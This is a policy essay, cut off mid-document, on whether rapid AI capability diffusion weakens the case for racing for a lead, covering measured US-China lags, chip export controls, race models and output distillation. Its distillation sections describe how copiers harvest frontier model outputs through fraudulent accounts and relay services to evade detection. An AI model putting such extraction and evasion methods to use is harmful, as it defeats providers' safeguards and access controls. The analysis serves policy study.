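# Whether the fast spread of AI capabilities favours cooperation and defence over racing for a lead

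## What fast diffusion means and what strategies it is said to favour

In AI policy, a *lead* is the advantage in AI capability that one country or developer holds over its nearest rival. At the end of 2026 American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold the lead, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot follow some months behind. (Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, put the gap at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026); Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought in November that it could reach nine.)

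*Racing* means developing AI as fast as possible to gain or keep a lead over rivals. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability, by any route, from those who first had it to others. Diffusion has been fast in AI, and the case for racing looks weaker if rivals catch up quickly whatever the leader does. Some people conclude that governments should stop trying to stay ahead and instead work on restricting a few dangerous abilities, reaching international agreements, or making society harder to harm. Others think that even a few months' lead is very valuable if it comes at the right time.

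A "six-month gap" can mean two things. The *lag* is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The *catch-up time* is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. Suppose a follower's best model in December matches the leader's best model from June. The lag is six months. If the leader stopped in December, the follower might catch up in three months because it could study and copy a finished system, or it might take a year because it had too few chips for the next step. Claims about "the lead" often leave open which gap is meant, as well as the questions Bauschard (2026) raises in *The Race to What?* about which capabilities a country is supposed to lead on, by how much, and for how long.

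### How capabilities spread

Published ideas spread most freely. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls this "idea fluidity". His examples are the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), chain-of-thought reasoning, and training with human feedback. Researchers published all three, and others quickly copied and improved them. Dotterrer contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, for which the physics is in textbooks but the enriched uranium is scarce. AI chips are sold commercially around the world in growing numbers, and are much harder to withhold than uranium.

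Researchers who change employers or countries take with them knowledge that published papers leave out. This route may matter less between the United States and China than people assume. According to figures Dotterrer cites, researchers moved between countries less in 2022 than in 2019, while China's share of top researchers rose from 11 to 28 percent. Nearly all of the roughly two hundred authors behind R1, the DeepSeek model that rivalled the best American systems in January 2025, had studied at Chinese universities. They started from Western techniques and worked with few chips. So some of what looks like leakage is Chinese researchers' own competence, which closing off American laboratories would not remove.

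An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, outsiders produced compressed and specialised versions within weeks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that users of open weights can also remove any safeguards built into the model.

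A state can steal weights that a company keeps private. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a five-level security scale whose top level means withstanding the best-resourced state attackers. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that a few months of quick fixes would get them to level four. A thief with the skill to run and improve the stolen model could erase a lead almost immediately.

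Capabilities can spread without a leak if others rediscover them independently. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives the example of public-key cryptography, which the British signals agency GCHQ invented and kept secret, and which academics published years later after inventing it themselves. Anyone clever enough can discover facts about mathematics and the physical world, and a good enough AI might discover them sooner.

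### Why copying outputs weakens chip controls

The remaining route is *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. Distillation matters more than the other routes for American policy, because that policy relies on chips.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The reasoning is that training a leading model and experimenting to find better training methods both take enormous computing power, or *compute*, so a country with fewer chips should fall further and further behind.

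Distillation gets around much of this. The follower sends a strong model a very large number of questions through the same interface that paying customers use. It records the answers, along with the reasoning behind them where it can, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The leader has already done the trial and error that made the answers good, so the follower needs fewer chips to reach a similar level. Chip controls don't stop the follower from obtaining these answers, which leave the country as text.

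In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy and credit it with significantly shorter development times and lower costs. Anthropic describes thousands of fraudulent accounts harvesting its models' answers. The agencies and Anthropic both have a stake in the matter, Anthropic especially, since it sells one of the copied products and wants tighter controls. But Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which also show Chinese entities training domestic models on American output. Reuters concluded that the practice could undercut the chip curbs.

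Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks companies may be able to stop direct extraction fairly simply but have no good way to stop rivals from buying other people's conversations with the models.

Chip controls still have some use. Distilling a model requires a minimum amount of compute, as Anthropic notes, so a tighter chip supply hampers copying too. A country also needs chips to run models for millions of users, however it got the models.

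### The argument and the reply

Here is the argument against defending a lead, with the later sections that test each premise.

1. Leads in AI erode within months. (See *How long leads last and how the gap is measured*.)
2. Nobody can stop the erosion at a tolerable cost. (See *What nuclear weapons, missiles and encryption show about short leads and controls*.)
3. A lead that erodes is worth little. (See *Whether a lead of a few months could become decisive* and *How the spread of capabilities changes the incentive to race*.)
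4. So effort should go elsewhere. One candidate is *capability nonproliferation*, which means keeping specific dangerous abilities from spreading without trying to preserve a general lead. (See *Restricting specific dangerous capabilities instead of keeping a general lead*.) Another is agreements between rivals, which have to guard against *breakout*, a secret advance by a party that has agreed to hold back. (See *What the United States and China can agree on and verify*.) The last is *societal resilience*, a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm once a capability is widespread. (See *Preparing society before a dangerous capability spreads*.)

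And the reply:

1. What counts is who leads at a few critical moments. Whether the lead lasts afterwards matters much less. (See *Whether a lead of a few months could become decisive*.)
2. At such a moment a few months can be enough. The lead may compound, through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. (See the same section.) It may pay for *pacing*, a deliberate slowing of capability gains so that safety work can keep up. (See *How long a leader can slow down, alone or by agreement*.) Or it may let defenders act before attackers have the same tools. (See *What happened when cyber-capable models were held back in 2026*.)
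3. Policy can preserve a lead of that length, even if it cannot preserve one for good. (See *How long leads last and how the gap is measured*.)
4. So a short lead is worth protecting. (*What the evidence supports* weighs this against the argument above.)

Both sides can accept that leads erode in months, and even that a permanent lead is impossible. They disagree about whether an eroding lead is worth little.

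Anthropic's example of a critical moment is April 2026, when it gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own and chain them together. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The example shows some benefit from a head start, but the evidence is a count of bugs fixed rather than attacks prevented, and it comes from the model's developer.

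Each side also has a gap that its supporters tend to overlook. The argument against racing depends on its alternatives working, but fast diffusion makes at least one of them harder, because an ability that reaches a rival state within months will probably reach criminals not long after. The reply depends on the leader recognising the critical moment when it comes, and then using the head start for safety or defence rather than to get further ahead.

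### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether diffusion defeats a policy depends on what the policy targets. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of target. A *frontier target* concerns the strongest models at any given time. For example, a policy might limit how many actors can build the giant computing clusters that train such models. A *fixed-capability target* concerns one level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, regardless of how capable the strongest models have become.

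The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so those who can afford it remain few and visible, but once somebody has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it keeps falling. Dotterrer estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed by about a factor of three each year, even without better chips. At that rate, a fixed level of ability needs a ninth of the original compute after two years and a twenty-seventh after three. Toner reckons that a task that needs a world-class cluster today will often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later; Dotterrer puts the delay at twelve months.

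Chip export controls are thus a reasonable tool for a frontier target, but Toner writes that they are useless against someone stacking eight processors in a basement. To hold a fixed-capability target permanently, a government would have to monitor more and more people, more and more closely, with diminishing effect. She would treat the delay before a dangerous ability becomes common as an *adaptation buffer*, time in which to build defences.

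"AI is spreading too fast to control" combines two claims, one about keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and one about keeping a lead over rival states. Restrictions might fail to keep a bioweapons capability from terrorists but still keep China a year behind the frontier. The reverse is also possible, at least for a while.

### Two questions that decide the answer

The premises so far leave open what kind of technology AI will become. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) sort possible futures by three questions. The first is whether progress leads to superintelligence, AI that far outpaces humans and improves itself, or to "bounded and jagged" AI, which is impressive but uneven and eventually hits limits, at least for a time. The second is whether catching up is easy or hard, and the third is whether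 China is racing for the frontier. Together they give eight possible worlds, or four without the question about China.

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Progress leads to superintelligence | The first to arrive may stay ahead for good. Protecting chips and weights matters most, and an emergency national programme becomes thinkable. | Others arrive soon after the first. Resilience matters most, but a short period of sole possession still has its uses. |
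| Progress stays bounded and jagged | A long contest of innovation, or a comfortable American lead. Steady investment makes sense; emergency spending does not. | Nobody keeps an advantage for long. Countries compete to put AI to work and to sell it abroad, and secrecy brings little. |

People disagree about whether AI is heading towards superintelligence. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of the frontier laboratories expect scaling up present methods to keep working, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed a great deal without being anything like a superintelligent agent.

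The argument against defending a lead is strongest where AI is easy to copy but not decisive (bottom right of the table), and the reply is strongest where AI is decisive but hard to copy (top left). Where AI is both decisive and easy to copy (top right), the ease of copying does not settle which strategy is better. If China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman still recommend, in effect, "racing defensively". This means keeping up at the frontier while adding new layers of protection, because even a brief lead for a rival would create a period of vulnerability. But they also think the danger of superintelligence reaching rogue states and terrorists might make a restraint agreement between Washington and Beijing more viable, though it would be hard to enforce.

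The map simplifies in at least two ways. First, governments can change which column applies, because export controls make catching up harder. How much the controls help depends on why catching up was easy. Sullivan and Feldman think they would be nearly useless if China had its own supply of good chips, but would still delay a rival that relies on copying. Second, the map leaves out a middle row. Pruet and colleagues describe "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas, and give cybersecurity as the current example. With such AI, a lead of a few months could matter enormously in one field and hardly at all in another.

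### Who holds which position

Anthropic wants to extend the US lead over China, and argues that closing loopholes in the chip controls and curbing distillation could secure an advantage of 12 to 24 months. Much of the Washington debate starts from a similar aim. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk 2026) made a similar case after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Sullivan also wants to stay ahead, but warned at Harvard against doing so at the expense of safety. Sebastian Mallaby, on the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *The AI Trilemma* (2026), suspected that the contest may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy.

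Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) separate the two kinds of target in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They would use nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and would have the great powers deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such attempt. Toner responds to the part about terrorists with her case for buffers, which is narrower than its title suggests. She supports short delays that give defenders time, and she excludes frontier targets and the danger of AI systems escaping control from her argument.

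In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and institutions to adapt more slowly. They consider resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation is in a country's own interest. They say that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that a small lead may not bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to impose one's will on all rivals. Anthropic also favours talking to China about safety, so the disagreement is partly about what has to come first. Anthropic expects those talks to go best if America already has a large advantage, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the pursuit of that advantage to convince China that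 it has to race.

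## How long leads last and how the gap is measured

Estimates published in 2026 put Chinese AI anywhere from a couple of weeks to nine months behind American AI, although all were based on the same handful of models. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how people measure the gap.

### What the estimates measure

Nearly all the estimates rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for scoring models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than fifty of them into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average would mislead, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken them all. So the index gives every model a capability C, gives every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and picks the values that best fit all the scores at once:

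expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point.

Epoch measures the lag on a given day by taking the best open-weight model and finding the last date on which the frontier was no better. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. The frontier passed Kimi's score when Gemini 3 Pro came out, so Kimi was five months behind on its release day. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives.

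But the margin of error on Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released three days later. Epoch resolves this kind of uncertainty in the open model's favour. It resamples the benchmark data many times and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. This produces an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, which is the figure people usually quote. The average would be six months if Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

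Other estimates measure the gap in different ways. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, ran its own evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, used data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated lags for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. A commenter called StanislavKrym did the same for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in a reply to Abu Baker (2026), *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. The writer Dan Wang estimated the gap as a range in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

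| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to end of 2025 | Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, ECI | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the frontier, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | The same, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
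| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open and closed models, task length | 4.4 |
| StanislavKrym, in Abu Baker's thread | October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the frontier, ECI | 6 |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | Chinese and American laboratories | 6 to 9 |

Some rows compare countries and others compare open models with closed ones. These gaps used to be quite different. From the start of 2023 to October 2025, Epoch put the average lag at three months for open models, but at seven months for Chinese models over nearly the same period. This is probably partly because some of the best early open models came from Meta in America and Mistral in France. The best open models now come from China, so the two gaps have mostly merged.

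### Kimi K3 and the choice of tests

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights eleven days later. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Fable 5 had been out for 37 days and GPT-5.6 Sol for seven. In Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026), analysts said the gap could shrink to weeks. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag.

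The case for "weeks" depends heavily on the choice of tests. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship, on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But as scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or *agentic* work (carrying out tasks over many steps with tools). None tested cybersecurity, biology or long documents, and they included little serious mathematics. When Epoch ran its own hard mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

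This explains why scaling01 could get two such different lags for one model. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is very good, while the ECI is broader. Neither lag is wrong. The coding result matters in its own right because Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that gets the most speed out of AI chips, which makes research experiments cheaper. But British and American government testers found it significantly below the newest models in cyber ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

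Benchmark scores may also make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. A developer can tune a model to do well on public tests without making it much better at anything else. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspected this of Kimi K3 in his newsletter *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), where he calls the practice "benchmaxxing". The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort, which usually takes far more computation than rivals use. He guessed that the lag was six months, and at least four.

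Private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, give a cleaner comparison. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. The dataset is small, at about 110 points, but Epoch also cites weak performance on private tests as a reason its four-month estimate of the gap may be too short.

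In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its index to include harder reasoning, scientific research tasks and more private tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Newer American models may explain part of the fall. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) thinks the revision was reasonable, because long autonomous work and hard scientific problems are now what matters. 祁 also suspects that older tests had hidden part of the gap.

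Percentages are the least informative way to state a gap, because a few percent of a score can be a lot of progress. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had declared the difference between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7 percent in March. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the lead at around 3 percent. Epoch's average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was eight points, about 5 percent of the leader's score. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, also differ by roughly eight points.

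### Unreleased models and forward-looking gaps

A lag measures how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level, so it doesn't reflect the leader's progress since then. If an American company doubled its lead in capability tomorrow with a single model, the release would not lengthen China's lag that day.

A forward-looking gap instead measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. It is less certain because it requires a forecast. scaling01 fitted trend lines to past ECI scores and projected that in March 2027 Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had given to selected partners in April 2026. The projected gap is eleven months, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen. Moonshot's own trend was steeper and gave about eight and a half months. These gaps are about twice as long as the backward-looking lag for the same country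 in the same month. They also differ from the catch-up time, because the trend lines come from a period in which American companies kept advancing and releasing models that others could learn from.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 162 in October does not show that it beat this forecast. Mythos Preview's estimated score was 161, but it was probably still ahead, because Epoch recalculates all its scores as new results come in and those at the top had risen by two or three points in the meantime. Fable 5, for example, had 160 in scaling01's July calculation and 163 in a later comparison. StanislavKrym's method avoids the problem by comparing scores from the same version of the index. GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on 23 April, exactly six months before Kimi's release.

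That six-month figure is based only on publicly released models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before any outside partner. If that version was already above Kimi K3.1 Pro's level, the lag was eight months. Moonshot presumably also had its model for a while before releasing it, so the fair figure is between six and eight months. scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 looked so close in July partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models, given legal uncertainty and the models' abilities in areas such as cyber and biological weapons. If so, some of the apparent erosion of the American lead was due to delayed releases.

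The lag in mid-2026 was shorter than it used to be, but thezvi calls the months "denser" because AI now improves more in each one. A six-month lag in 2026 can therefore mean a larger gap in capability than a longer lag did in 2023.

### Where the follower's progress comes from

In tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, the lag matters less than what would happen to it if American companies slowed down. That depends on what is driving Chinese progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide the inputs in two:

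- *Home-grown* inputs are China's own computing power, researchers and data.
- *US-derived* inputs are smuggled chips, distillation, practice environments for training that Chinese companies buy from American suppliers, espionage and returning researchers, and the help Chinese developers get from using American models in their work.

If the leader stopped, a follower that depended entirely on its own inputs would keep going at the same speed, while one that depended on copying the leader's answers would eventually run out of new ones to copy.

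Chinese developers have much less computing power for making advances of their own. Wang estimates that the US has roughly seven times China's computing capacity, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, puts it at about nine times. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Companies with so little compute have to use it more efficiently, as DeepSeek has done.

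It is still surprising that followers stay so close. By a crude calculation from Dotterrer's threefold yearly saving in compute, a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute would have to wait two years to train what the leader can train today. The observed lag is less than half that. Part of the discrepancy may not be real, because national totals include compute that isn't used for training, and American companies use much of theirs to serve customers. But followers also seem to benefit from something besides the yearly saving.

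scaling01 found that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), had been gaining on the Artificial Analysis index faster than American ones since about August 2025. It listed several possible reasons besides distillation, none of which requires access to an American model's outputs. The leader shows which direction works, so followers can avoid many failed experiments. Public benchmarks are also easy to train for. Finally, Moonshot and Zhipu may just be the two Chinese companies whose gambles succeeded.

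### How much distillation contributes

Nobody has credibly estimated how much distillation has contributed to narrowing the gap between US and Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but they and the official each have an interest in the answer they gave.

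The documents Reuters collected help explain why the practice is cheap. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and ended up with 10,750 examples for further training of an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. A former Alibaba engineer said the attraction was that one expensive query could be used repeatedly. But we can't tell from an academic paper about improving an existing model how many months of a company's progress came from copying. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

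The best-known figures on the scale of distillation come from Anthropic. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, compiled them in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba-affiliated operators, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These figures are one company's allegations, and they are lower bounds that cover different periods.

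Even if the counts are accurate, they are a poor guide to who benefited. Moonshot built the strongest Chinese model with about an eighth of the exchanges attributed to Alibaba. DeepSeek, which had by far the fewest, came closest to the frontier in January 2025. A few well-chosen answers may be worth more than millions of ordinary ones, these companies may have been copying from someone else as well, or their own engineering may explain most of their progress.

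The timing also weakens the case that distillation is the main cause of the narrowing. On SCSP's reading of Epoch's chart, the American lead fell from about 26 ECI points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. So most of the narrowing came before the large campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, although Chinese researchers were already using OpenAI's answers in 2024. SCSP, which wants stronger protection against distillation, accepts that the convergence does not establish causation and that Chinese companies have made real engineering gains.

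tilmanr and Schaeffer have a better reason for concentrating on distillation, which is that it may be both important and fixable. It is hard to stop Chinese researchers from having good ideas. American companies control access to their own models, at least in principle, so distillation could deserve attention even if it turned out to explain only a modest part of the progress.

### Attempts to slow the copying

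As a first defence, OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict by contract the use of their outputs to train competing models. Anthropic also looks for fraudulent accounts, and its disclosures in February and June 2026 cited about 49,000 of them. But many requests come through relays that hide who is sending them, which SCSP calls "transfer stations", and some of the relays' customers only want to use a good model rather than copy it. Copiers also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

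The American government became involved in 2026. The White House issued a memorandum on distillation in April, and a bill on model theft has been before the House of Representatives. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique, which it is, and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments, according to Reuters' American source. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies. In November, the US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips.

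The gap may then have widened, since Kimi K3 was four to five months behind in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro was six months behind in October. Ahmed, who thinks the gap may be nine months, links it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. 祁 also thinks American companies are now forcing followers to rely more on their own compute, data and methods.

I would not read much into this yet, if the question is whether the crackdown works.

 

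A difference of a month or so between two models is within the method's margin of error, and lags always vary with release dates. 祁 also gives weight to a rival explanation, that American models have begun to speed up the research behind their own successors, which would widen the gap even if copying continued unchanged. Convincing evidence that reduced copying had widened the gap would be a lag that kept growing over several Chinese releases, measured on a fixed set of private tests, and that grew more for the companies that had copied most.

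### Which claims about erosion hold

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of the falling cost of reaching a given level of performance, which help separate two meanings of "erosion". The *access effect* is that more developers can afford that level. The *performance effect* is that every developer, including the leader, gets a better model for the same money.

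Suppose the leader can use 900 units of compute and the follower 100, and training efficiency triples in a year. The follower can now train a model that would have needed 300 units the year before, so it gains capabilities the leader already had. But the leader can now train a model that would have needed 2,700 units, so it gains new capabilities, and the ratio of their compute is still nine to one. On this account, capabilities spread quickly, but the developers with the most compute stay ahead. The exception is tasks with a performance ceiling. Once a model does such a task as well as anyone needs, extra compute brings the leader little, and the follower catches up.

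The measurements since 2023 fit this fairly well. A given level of ability does not stay exclusive to American developers for long. Chinese developers have usually matched it within four to nine months, and have often released the weights. In some kinds of coding, the delay has been only weeks. A policy that depends on today's best abilities remaining exclusively American for years is unlikely to succeed.

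A lead can last for years even though each ability in it is exclusive for only a few months, provided that the leader keeps developing new ones. In Epoch AI's data, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and the gap with China never fell below four months. The broader estimates for 2026 still put China four months or more behind.

Serious attempts to restrict distillation are only months old, so it is not yet clear whether anyone can stop a lead from eroding without unacceptable downsides. The hope of keeping a long lead also needs better evidence, since Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months is well above every current estimate in the table, and the longest gap Epoch has recorded since 2023 is 14 months.

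## How the spread of capabilities changes the incentive to race

Fast diffusion could make racing less attractive, because the winner will soon have to share whatever it won. It could also make a race more intense, because a leader with a rival close behind risks losing its lead if it slows down. Economists and AI researchers have built simple mathematical models that show when each effect is larger. Nobody has fitted these models to data on AI developers, so the numbers below are illustrations. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions each conclusion depends on.

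### Racing by cutting corners on safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a *capability* c, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a *safety level* s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

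A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*, or how much it minds a rival winning. At e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the follower to overtake it.

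1. If the leader chooses safety s and the follower stays behind, the follower can expect a payoff of s(1 − e).
2. To win instead, the follower has to make up for being D less capable, so its own safety level must be just under s − D. Its expected payoff is then also just under s − D.
3. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s − D is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

So the leader chooses a safety level of s = D/e when D is less than e, and complete safety when D is at least e. The follower sets its safety at s − D, which makes its score equal to the leader's, and the leader would lose if it were any more careful.

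For example, suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If the follower cuts the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. The same team wins in both cases, so the follower's progress only makes a disaster more likely.

Diffusion can also bring new teams into the race. Suppose enmity is 1, every team knows every team's capability, and capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.5. Armstrong and colleagues' formula then gives an average risk of 52 percent with two teams and 75 percent with five, because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the two teams in a two-team race.

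This is a good argument for a large lead, but it depends on the leader using that lead for safety. In the model the leader always does, because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. A real AI company earns more from a better product, so it may use its lead to get further ahead instead.

### When diffusion also makes losing less costly

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as fixed while the lead varies. The spread of capabilities may also change how much the loser loses, though this is an extension of their model and not one of their results.

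*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives two reasons why enmity between countries might be high. The countries may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race badly damages a country's security. Diffusion should reduce the second kind of enmity, because a country that can copy the winner's system within a few months has less to fear from losing.

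If the diffusion that cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 also cut enmity from 0.5 to 0.125, the leader's safety level is 0.1 / 0.125 = 0.8, and the risk is back to 20 percent.

| Lead D | Enmity e | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0% |

Unless safety is complete, the danger of the race depends only on the ratio of D to e. Diffusion makes the race more dangerous if it shrinks the lead by a larger proportion than it shrinks the harm from losing, and less dangerous if it does the opposite.

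Expecting enmity to fall fourfold is optimistic, because the part that comes from existing hostility may not fall at all. If existing hostility accounted for 0.2 of the original 0.5, enmity would still be 0.2 even if copying removed all the rest. With a lead of 0.1, the risk would then be 50 percent, which is lower than 80 percent but well above the original 20 percent.

There is another problem. A loser that copies the winner's system will also run it, perhaps with fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues analyse races in which both sides' precautions affect the risk. Let w be the winner's share of the responsibility for safety, from 1 (only the winner matters) down to 0.5 (both matter equally). When neither side knows how capable it is, the safety level each chooses is proportional to

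w + (1 − w)(1 − e)

until it reaches the maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, going from w = 1 to w = 0.5 reduces this factor from 1 to 0.55, so each side takes little more than half the precautions. The reason is that a country's precautions still cost it just as much speed, while more of the benefit goes to its rival. With enmity at 0.125, the factor only falls to 0.94. So the spread of a dangerous system does much more harm to safety between countries that already mind losing to each other.

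### Spillovers and the incentive to do research

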